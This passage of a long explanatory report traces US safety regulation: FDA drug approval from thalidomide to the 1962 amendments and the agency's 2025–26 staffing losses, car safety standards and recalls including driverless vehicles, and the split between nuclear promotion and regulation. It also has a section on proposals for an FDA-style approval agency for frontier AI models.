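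On 30 November Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. The FDA has estimated that the drug affected more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. Kelsey had not predicted missing arms and legs, and she later called her objections largely theoretical. But under the 1938 Act she didn't have to prove that the drug caused harm. If she had needed to, the evidence available in 1960 would not have kept thalidomide off the market.

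The Act had a large gap in its control of experimental drugs, however. Merrell had distributed thalidomide far beyond the thirty or forty investigators it had named to the FDA, and had told some doctors that they need not bother much with records. The FDA learned of this only after Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Seventeen American children had thalidomide injuries, some because their mothers had taken pills that Merrell distributed as experimental.

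News of Kelsey's role revived a drug bill already before Congress, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. The amendments required companies to prove that their drugs were effective, obtain informed consent from trial participants, and report side effects. They also ended automatic approval.

| | 1906 | 1938 | 1962 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the maker must show before sale | Nothing | Safety | Safety and efficacy |
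| If officials do nothing | The drug is on sale | Sale may begin after 60 days | Sale may not begin |
| Who has to act to protect the public | Officials, by going to court | Officials, by objecting in time | Nobody: the drug waits for approval |

### How approval works today

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then tells the FDA that it intends to test the drug on people. It may begin these trials after 30 days unless the agency stops it. Human trials normally have three phases.

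| Phase | Usual number of participants | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a tolerable dose |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Look for a benefit and for common side effects |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment |

The company then submits its results, its manufacturing methods and a proposed label. FDA reviewers examine the data, often re-analyse them, and can send inspectors to the factory and the trial sites. The agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting an ordinary application for review, or six for a drug that promises a major advance. By law it must refuse approval if the safety tests are inadequate or show that the drug is unsafe, if the factory cannot ensure quality, if the label is misleading, or if there is no "substantial evidence" of benefit. The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled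 investigations". If the agency refuses, it lists the faults, and the company can resubmit the application.

Trials with a few thousand patients can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of seeing no case at all. Once a drug is on sale, companies must therefore report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them. The FDA can order further studies or a new warning, and it can withdraw its approval.

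### How the power to refuse changed research

Researchers had run controlled trials before 1962, including a British trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis published in 1948. But until then, American companies could support an application with testimonials like those Merrell sent to Kelsey. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the authority to refuse a drug also gave the FDA the power to define what counts as evidence. The agency wrote the three phases into its rules in 1963 and spelled out the features of a well-controlled study in 1970. Companies that wanted to sell in the largest drug market had to hire people who could run such studies, and university researchers and foreign regulators adopted the same concepts.

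Kelsey worked at the FDA during this change. The thalidomide application filled four volumes, while later ones ran to 150 or 200. From the late 1960s she led the division that checked the work of clinical investigators, as FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts.

The agency also applied the new standard to older drugs. Expert panels reviewed about 3,400 that had come onto the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and the FDA eventually judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Much of the research on drugs exists because a regulator requires it, whereas the government paid for research on boiler safety before it had a working inspectorate.

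### Fewer drugs, and later ones

The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) makes the best-known case against the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year as drugs in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed most of the shortfall to the amendments. He then tested whether the law had screened out bad drugs. If it had, doctors should have stayed with new drugs longer after 1962 than before, but he found little sign that they did. He estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drugs.

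Peltzman's first result has held up better than his second. Introductions of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and they also fell in countries that had not changed their laws. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) allowed for this by comparing the United States with Britain. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, so regulation may explain much of the American decline but hardly all of it. Peltzman's test of quality assumes that doctors learn from experience which drugs work, and the 1,000 ineffective drugs are strong evidence that they often don't.

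Other critics counted drugs that reached Americans late. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found nearly four times as many drugs available only in Britain as only in America. This "drug lag" surely led to deaths, but a delay does harm only if the drug is good. Practolol, a heart drug that Britain had and America lacked, turned out to damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Thalidomide would also have counted as drug lag in 1961.

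Regulators have a reason to err toward delay, since the victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue, while people who die waiting for a good one usually don't know that it exists. AIDS patients did know about experimental drugs, and in October 1988 the activist group ACT UP protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to them. Its members also studied trial design, criticised particular protocols and won seats on research committees. The FDA had already begun to loosen its rules, and in 1992 it created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early indicator, such as a count of immune cells, but requires it to confirm the benefit afterwards.

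Such indicators can mislead. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987 based on a trial in which 19 patients died on placebo and only one died on the drug. A later European trial, Concorde, tested it in infected people who had no symptoms yet. Their cell counts improved, but they lived no longer than those who started treatment later.

### Fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress also let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers and promised to meet deadlines, and reviews became much faster. Congress renews the programme every five years, after the FDA develops performance goals in consultation with industry, patients and others. The current goals run to September 2027, according to an FDA performance report. The arrangement gives companies some influence over how their regulator works and a reason to want it well staffed.

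Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to need severe new warnings or to be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found the pattern again in 2012. The pattern doesn't prove that haste caused the problems, because reviewers may leave the most doubtful drugs until last. Together, the two findings favour paying for more reviewers over setting them tighter deadlines.

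### The agency in 2025 and 2026

The FDA then lost many of its reviewers. The agency's hiring tables, *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research*, show that the drug centre shrank by 18% in the year to September 2025, from 6,044 employees to 4,951. The centre for vaccines and other biological products lost 16%. Beasley's *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics* reported in July 2026 that more than 3,000 people had left the agency through cuts and departures.

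The FDA has been slow to rebuild its staff. In the summer of 2026 it was trying to fill 2,200 posts. By the end of September the drug centre had gained a net 10 employees and the biologics centre had lost another 36, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November. Yet the FDA seems to have met most of its review deadlines, and investment analysts described its decisions that autumn as more predictable.

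Political pressure may be harder to fix. Marty Makary, who resigned as commissioner in May 2026, said that tobacco companies had used their government connections to press him to approve fruit-flavoured vapes, and that he had refused. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner* reports that Brenner, who was named acting commissioner in late November, directed officials in 2025 to delay an expected decision on a COVID-19 vaccine. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, warned that a series of temporary heads would probably be more open to influence from the health secretary. Beasley reports that the health department denies that politics drives reviews.

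None of this required a change in the drug approval law. Automatic approval would have made the loss of staff more dangerous, because an overworked agency would have let drugs through by missing its deadlines. Under the 1962 rule, patients and companies wait when the agency falls behind. The rule does not protect against a political appointee who wants to approve a bad drug or block a good one.

### An FDA for AI?

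Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, wants a similar agency for frontier AI models. Developers would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it, and the agency could audit them and would collect reports of harm after release. She argues that drug approval turned a race to the bottom into a race to the top. She overstates the standard for approval, since American law does not generally require a new drug to be at least as good as existing ones, and many win approval by beating a placebo. But her main point fits the earlier example of the two developers, because a company gains little from finishing first if it isn't allowed to sell its product.

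*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carpenter and Carson Ezell, defines approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. Frontier AI meets some of the conditions for such regulation. Only a few companies can afford to build the largest models, they usually release them on a definite date, and they need customers. Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless conclude that a simple copy of the drug system would fit AI badly, for four reasons.

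First, an AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A pill has a fixed composition, so the pills sold are the same as those tested in the trial. Developers update an AI model after release, and customers retrain it or connect it to other software, so an agency would have to decide which changes need a new approval.

The harms from frontier models are also deeply uncertain. A drug trial estimates how often something happens in a known kind of patient, but nobody can yet describe all the ways a frontier model might cause a disaster, let alone sample from them. An AI reviewer would often be unable to name the missing study the way Kelsey could.

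Harm from AI can also spread to people who never used the product, whereas a drug trial mostly measures effects on the people who take the drug. Responsibility is divided among those who train a model, adapt it, host it and build it into services, so it is less clear who should apply for approval and who should answer for a failure.

Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing methods, and experience with lighter forms of AI regulation, to remove some of these obstacles, and they do not rule out approval. The thalidomide case suggests another obstacle. Merrell's pills, distributed in the name of research, injured children before any approval, and an AI system can likewise do harm while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. Approval before sale would come too late to prevent such harm. The closer model is the rule that a drug company must notify the FDA before it gives a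 new compound to the first volunteer.

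## Car safety standards and recalls

In the United States, a new car needs no approval before sale, unlike a new drug. Manufacturers certify that their own models meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can make them recall cars that fail a standard or turn out to have a dangerous defect. Congress created this system in 1966 after outsiders campaigned for it, and one of their allies took charge of the agency in 1977.

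### Crash research that carmakers left unused

For decades, road safety campaigns mostly told people to drive carefully. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a midair collision as a trainee pilot in 1917, wanted to know why some people lived through crashes that killed others. He studied people who survived falls from great heights and concluded that the body can withstand large forces if something spreads them out. From the early 1950s, his group at Cornell University collected police and medical reports on car crashes. They found that doors often burst open and that people thrown out of the car were much more likely to die.

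Engineers knew fairly early that a car should keep its doors shut and its passengers in their seats. In 1956 Ford advertised stronger door latches and optional lap belts, but Chevrolet outsold it that year. The industry concluded that safety didn't sell, and few cars changed. The evidence for this conclusion was weak, since buyers choose cars for many reasons and could not see in a showroom which one would protect them. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), a study for NHTSA, indexes the risk of death in the average vehicle on the road, holding drivers and roads constant. The index fell from 100 in 1955 to 99.6 in 1960.

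### Nader and General Motors

In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of ignoring what researchers had learned. Its first chapter blamed the Chevrolet Corvair's rear suspension for crashes in which drivers lost control. General Motors, which was fighting about a hundred lawsuits over the car, hired private detectives to follow Nader and question his acquaintances about his private life. In March 1966 the company's president apologised to him before a Senate subcommittee. Nader also sued and put much of the $425,000 settlement into his consumer campaigns.

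Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966. The scandal probably did more for the bill than the case against the Corvair, which was weak. NHTSA reported in 1972 that the car handled about as well as similar models of its time, though Nader's broader point did not depend on the Corvair. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) explains that Congress expected the new agency to make manufacturers develop safety technology they would not otherwise pursue. Congress added the recall power almost as an afterthought.

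### Haddon's matrix

The agency's first head was William Haddon, a physician who had studied the part alcohol plays in fatal crashes. He treated injury as the result of energy reaching the body faster than the body can bear, so preventing the crash was only one way to prevent the injury. He later set out the options for preventing injury in a table, now called the Haddon matrix. The table could be used to analyze, for example, a hypothetical crash in which a tired driver without a seat belt slides off a wet road at night, hits a tree, and waits forty minutes for an ambulance.

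| | Driver | Car | Surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the crash | Sleeps before the trip | Electronic stability control stops the slide | The road drains properly |
| During the crash | Wears a belt | The steering column collapses instead of crushing the chest | A guardrail keeps the car from the tree |
| After the crash | Can phone for help | The fuel tank does not leak | An ambulance is based nearby |

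Any one of these might have saved the driver. Haddon's agency focused on the car because it could do the most there. A few companies designed nearly every model, and a collapsible steering column works no matter how tired the driver is.

Joan Claybrook had worked on the 1966 bill as a congressional aide, then for Haddon, and then as a lobbyist for Nader. President Carter appointed her to run NHTSA in 1977. Before the end of that year Nader called on her to resign, partly because he thought a new air-bag rule gave manufacturers too many years to comply. Under Claybrook, the agency pushed Firestone into recalling millions of tyres, and from 1979 it published crash-test results for new models so that buyers could compare them.

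### How self-certification works

NHTSA writes performance standards, which set a required result and leave the design to the manufacturer. For example, a standard may specify a crash into a barrier and the maximum forces allowed on a dummy in the driver's seat. The manufacturer decides how to check that a model complies, and certifies each car with a label. NHTSA then buys some cars and has laboratories test them.

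A car can meet every standard and still have a dangerous defect. NHTSA looks for signs of defects in owners' complaints and in the reports of deaths, injuries and warranty claims that manufacturers must send it. If investigators find a pattern, they demand the company's records and may do their own engineering analysis. Most companies agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one, and they must offer the repair for free. A manufacturer that discovers a defect itself must report it within five working days.

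The law caps the civil penalty for reporting a defect late. In 2014 General Motors paid $35 million, the maximum at the time, over an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the air bags. Some employees had known about the problem for about a decade, and the company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The fine equalled roughly two hours of the company's revenue. By 2025 the cap had risen to about $139 million. Repairs, lawsuits and a $900 million settlement with prosecutors cost the company much more than the fine, so the expected penalty for hiding a defect depends mostly on the courts.

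### The air-bag dispute

An early federal standard required seat belts, but most people did not buckle them. In 1969, NHTSA therefore proposed requiring "passive restraints", such as air bags or automatic belts, which protect people without any action on their part. The rule then changed with nearly every administration.

| Year | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 1972 | NHTSA requires passive restraints in cars built from August 1975, but a court finds its test dummy insufficiently objective |
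| 1976 | President Ford's transportation secretary replaces the requirement with a trial programme |
| 1977 | President Carter's secretary restores it, starting with 1982 models |
| 1981 | President Reagan's administration rescinds it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rejects the rescission |
| 1984 | The Transportation Department issues a new rule, with a phase-in from September 1986 |
| 1991 | Congress orders air bags for all new cars and light trucks by the late 1990s |

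The 1972 court ruling left one temporary alternative in place, an interlock that kept the car from starting until people in the front seats buckled up. Supporters thought it might save 10,000 lives a year. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it.

A federal rule required new cars to have automatic seat belts or air bags. By 1981, manufacturers planned to comply in about 99% of cars by installing automatic belts that owners could detach. NHTSA dropped the rule, arguing that many owners would detach the belts, so a rule costing about a billion dollars might achieve little. Insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States v. State Farm* (1983), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the agency should have considered the obvious alternative of requiring air bags. Five also rejected its reasoning about the belts. The ruling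 meant that an agency had to justify dropping a safety rule as carefully as adopting one, but this protects only standards that an agency has already written.

The 1984 rule came after nearly fifteen years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation, by the Justice Department's count. Its requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population made people wear seat belts. Manufacturers lobbied for such laws, and many states passed them. Too few of these laws met the federal conditions to cancel the rule, so drivers eventually got air bags as well.

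Early air bags also killed people. NHTSA's test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, which encouraged manufacturers to fit powerful bags. By 2008 the agency had attributed more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes to air bags, and many of the victims were children. By then it had also changed its tests to allow gentler designs.

### From standards to recalls

In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst argue that the legal system pushed NHTSA away from writing standards and toward recalling defective cars. Between 1968 and 1978, the agency lost six of the ten court cases about its rules. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, but a rule meant to force new technology has to be written before that technology is in wide use. Manufacturers could also challenge a rule before anyone had tried to comply with it.

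Recalls were easier to defend than standards. If more than a trivial number of wheels or steering parts broke, judges let NHTSA order a recall without proving what had caused the failures or that anyone had been hurt. In 1974 Congress made repairs free and doubled the fines. White House economists began to review the costs and benefits of standards, but not of recalls. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80.

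The shift matters because defects cause few crashes. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, investigators blamed the condition of the vehicle in 130, or 2.4%, and some of those vehicles were old or badly maintained rather than defective. A good standard can protect people when the driver makes a mistake, which a recall usually can't do. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, complains that nobody knows whether recalls are worth their cost. A later statistical analysis by Bae and Benítez-Silva suggests that recalling a car model reduces its accidents by about 10%.

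Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, disputed this account before the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2013. He found that recalls did not rise after NHTSA's defeats in court, and that the agency kept issuing many rules. His count does show a drop, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–76 to 19 in 1977–86. In reply, Mashaw and Harfst look at the content of the later rules, which mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing. Content is the better test of whether an agency still makes manufacturers adopt new technology, because a count of documents gives a minor amendment the same weight as a new brake standard.

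A newer, more ambitious rule requires automatic emergency braking that works at up to about 62 miles an hour in some tests. NHTSA has found that current systems do not reliably avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*).

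### How many lives?

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. He combines records of fatal crashes with earlier studies of how much each technology reduces the risk of death. He compares against cars with 1960 technology and counts each improvement as reducing only the deaths that remain after earlier improvements.

| Technology added | Reduction in risk | Deaths remaining |
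| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 1,000 |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 879 |
| Lap-and-shoulder belt, worn | 42% | 510 |
| Frontal air bag | 25.3% | 381 |

The model runs this calculation backwards. For every 381 belted drivers who died in such crashes in cars with all three technologies, it estimates that the technologies saved another 619.

This estimate measures what the technologies achieved, and only part of that was due to the law. Kahane includes equipment that companies installed voluntarily or before a standard took effect. He also compares real traffic with a world in which cars never improved and nobody wore a belt. Belts account for more than half of the 27,621 lives saved in 2012. The annual figure rose fastest between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to 11,292, as states began to penalise people for not wearing the belts that their cars had contained for years.

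Risk compensation is another possible problem for Kahane's method. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman, the economist who criticised the 1962 drug amendments, argued that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. He fitted a model to death rates from 1947 to 1965 and projected it forward to 1972. Total deaths were about as high as projected, although engineering studies implied that they should have been lower. Fewer occupants had died than the model predicted, but more pedestrians had. If he was right, safer cars caused extra crashes, and Kahane's method would assume that those crashes would have happened anyway and count their survivors as lives saved by the technology.

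Peltzman looked for a large effect very early. Kahane estimates that the standards reduced occupant deaths by only about 5% in 1972, because most cars on the road were still old. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber reran Peltzman's analysis and found that the result depended on the mathematical form of the model. When they used another reasonable form, they found that the standards had saved lives.

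Later researchers had better data. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared states as their belt laws took effect, and found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA claimed. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others. Laws that let police stop a driver just for being unbelted raised belt use more than laws that required some other offence first. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that professional racing drivers crashed more often as their cars became safer, but injuries still fell. Riskier driving may therefore offset some of the benefit of safer cars, but the evidence is against Peltzman's claim that it offsets all of it.

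### Cars without drivers

Federal standards cover a car's brakes and lamps in detail, but none sets a minimum for how well software must drive. NHTSA therefore relies on reports of failures. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Two years later a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about twenty feet in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports and later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In 2025 the agency relaxed the order, and companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car needed towing.

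A company can recall driverless cars with a software update that reaches the whole fleet within days, but someone still has to check whether it worked. After Waymo updated its robotaxis to stop them from illegally passing school buses, reports of the same behaviour continued. By November 2026 nearly 2,900 vehicles were under federal investigation, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reported that NHTSA had also written to developers in July about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances.

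Few officials can judge such software. NHTSA lost about 10% of its staff to buyouts and firings in early 2025, including three of the seven or so people on its automated-vehicle team, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*. The wider Transportation Department shrank by 6.9% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026).

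In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In July it allowed Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years without meeting parts of eight standards. The exemption lets NHTSA issue operating authorisations and expand them as the technology matures (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026), which is closer to licensing than to self-certification.

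At the same time, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for the first performance standards for automated driving. NHTSA can already treat driving past a stopped school bus as a defect, but until it has such standards, it has no driving test that a company must pass before putting its cars on the road.

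## Nuclear power and the separation of promoter from regulator

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had the conflicting duties of building up a commercial nuclear industry and protecting the public from that industry's accidents. By contrast, the FDA and NHTSA do not have to help companies sell more drugs or cars. When the AEC's own researchers came to doubt a vital safety system, officials who wanted reactors built controlled their budgets and reports. Congress moved safety regulation to a separate agency in 1974, but later events showed that separation alone does not make a regulator effective.

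### One agency with two jobs

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies largely to keep ahead of the Soviet Union. Utilities were interested but wary of the cost and of accidents, according to an official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) therefore tried to write safety rules that would not scare them off. In 1955 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, said the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill the new industry at birth.

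To build and run a nuclear plant, a company needed a construction permit and then an operating licence from the AEC. The AEC granted the permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could be safe, and it could leave difficult questions until the company applied for the licence. By then the company had built the plant, so a refusal would have been very expensive.

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reported that it lacked the information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. While the application was pending, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners granted the permit by three to one and refused to show the experts' report to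 the governor of Michigan. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, although little radiation escaped.

Congress reacted in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the committee's reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor. Congressional staff also considered a separate regulatory agency but advised against it, mainly because it would have trouble recruiting qualified people.

### Cooling a reactor after it shuts down

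A large reactor of the early 1970s held about a hundred tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin metal tubes, with water flowing between them to carry off the heat. If a large pipe broke, the water would escape and the chain reaction would stop, but radioactive material in the fuel would keep producing heat. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 7% of full power. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 210 megawatts, enough to boil roughly 90 kilograms of water every second. The emergency core cooling system had to get water back around the fuel within a minute or so, before the tubes overheated and burst.

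The AEC had counted on the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In 1967 a task force concluded that the shell might fail in a large reactor, so public safety now depended on the emergency cooling system. Nobody had tested such a system at full scale, and operating experience came from plants of about 200 megawatts or less, but the AEC was issuing construction permits for reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts.

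In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho let the cooling water escape through a break in a model reactor. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. When the engineers injected emergency water, steam pressure kept it away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test did not prove that real emergency cooling systems would fail. But the engineers' computer programs had not predicted the result, and the AEC used similar programs to judge real reactors.

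The AEC tried to withhold the results, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria that limited the calculated temperature of the fuel tubes to 2,300°F. Every reactor in operation or up for a licence could meet them, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1974 account by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had found that fuel tubes swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees lower, which could block the flow of cooling water. The AEC cancelled their experiments that same month. William Cottrell, who directed the laboratory's nuclear safety research, protested that no one really knew what would happen in a core that lost its coolant.

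### The core cooling hearings

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT in 1969, became involved through Daniel Ford, a young economics graduate who wanted a public hearing on a new reactor near Boston. Ford and the MIT physicist Henry Kendall visited Oak Ridge and found that the scientists there shared many of their doubts. Kendall had calculated from the laboratory's measurements that about 85% of the fuel tubes might help block 70% or more of a cooling channel. An Oak Ridge manager told the AEC that Kendall was using the data properly.

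Objections like these began to hold up individual licences, so the AEC opened a single national hearing in January 1972. AEC employees made up the hearing board, as Ford and Kendall (1974) pointed out. Four reactor manufacturers and eighteen utilities took part, along with a coalition of sixty citizens' groups that relied on Ford and Kendall for technical advice. The coalition had no power to summon witnesses or documents, but after it threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the AEC released many of its internal memos.

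A memo written weeks before the interim criteria came out showed that two of the AEC's own reviewers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, thought the computer programs too uncertain to provide a clear basis for licensing. Norman Lauben, who had served on the task force behind the criteria, testified that lowering one variable by 20% could turn an acceptable cooling system into one that let the core melt. Other witnesses said an error of that size was within the uncertainty of measurement. Stephen Hanauer, who headed the task force, disagreed with Lauben but then admitted that Lauben understood the subject better than he did. An Oak Ridge metallurgist read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his reservations.

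Witnesses also explained why so little of this had reached the public. Milton Shaw ran the AEC's reactor development division, which wanted to build breeder reactors and also controlled safety research on ordinary ones. Robert Gillette reported in *Science* that from 1965 to 1968 the AEC had diverted or left unspent $12 million of its safety research money. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that his laboratory had been forced to cut almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Rosen had already lost his post, and Haire later lost his, officially for other reasons.

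Kendall told the board that the experts at Oak Ridge had the knowledge but could not make themselves heard. He said that he and Ford could speak freely because they did not work for the AEC.

The hearing took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. Before it ended, the AEC told its local boards to disregard the cooling question and go ahead with licensing seventeen plants. The final rule of December 1973 lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and made other fairly small changes, which Kendall had called largely cosmetic when the staff proposed them.

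Later research supported the critics' complaint about missing evidence more than their fears about the equipment. Starting in 1978, engineers in Idaho drained the coolant from a small working reactor, and the fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations predicted. But nobody had these results in 1972, because the AEC had let the project fall years behind schedule.

### A separate regulator

In 1973 a new AEC chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw and soon demanded his resignation. Critics wanted to go further and end the AEC's double role as promoter and regulator, while President Nixon wanted to split the agency to speed up reactor licensing after the Arab oil embargo. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and gave research and promotion to a body that later became part of the Department of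 Energy.

The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and its unsettled safety questions. In February 1976 three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned from General Electric's nuclear division. They told Congress that a serious accident was certain and only the time and place were in doubt. Bridenbaugh had worked on the company's Mark I containment, a relatively small shell that relies on a pool of water to condense steam, and he doubted it could withstand the forces of an accident. Hanauer had suggested in 1972 that the AEC discourage such designs. His colleague Joseph Hendrie found the idea attractive but warned that it could well mean the end of nuclear power. Hendrie became chairman of the NRC in 1977, and the Mark I plants kept running with some reinforcement.

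The NRC also inherited an AEC study that estimated that reactors posed far less risk than fires, dam failures and air crashes. Kendall's group and the Sierra Club had criticized a draft for seriously underestimating the hazards (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*). In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

### Three Mile Island

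Two months later, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let coolant escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators did not realise what was happening and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor.

Regulators had worried mainly about large pipe breaks, but this accident began with a small fault that people made worse. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. Operators there noticed in time, but nobody made sure operators at other plants learned from it.

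President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. It reported that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, and that the agency had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people who operated it. The commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept them and gave the chairman more power. The NRC tightened operator training, set up an office to study incidents, and stationed at least two resident inspectors at every plant. By 2009 most plants got the equivalent of three or more full-time inspectors, while the federal workplace safety agency had about one inspector for every 4,000 workplaces.

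Complaints that the NRC was too close to the industry continued. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who thought in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks, but they let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost through the top of the reactor vessel. Although the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, its inspector general concluded that it had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

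### How the industry policed itself

The Kemeny Commission also wanted the industry to set and police higher standards of its own. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It sends teams of experienced plant staff to inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but INPO announces them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of his peers.

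Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study based on well over a hundred interviews, credits INPO with much of the industry's improvement after Three Mile Island. The title refers to the utilities' shared fear that one company's accident could ruin them all. They were also tied financially, because since 1975 reactor owners have had to contribute if an accident at anyone's plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.

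The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how strong this pressure was. The dates come from *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, which the local campaign group TMI-Alert compiled.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| December 1984 | INPO finds "clear evidence of declining performance" |
| January 1986 | INPO's president writes to the company's chairman that standards are "unacceptably low" |
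| June 1986 | The NRC fines the company $200,000 for inattention, but its annual report praises the operators' attitude to safety |
| March 1987 | The NRC shuts the plant because operators have been sleeping and playing video games on duty |
| January 1988 | INPO's president dismisses the company's reorganisation plan as inadequate |
| February 1988 | The company's president resigns, and the state utility commission cuts its rates by $37 million a year until the plant restarts |
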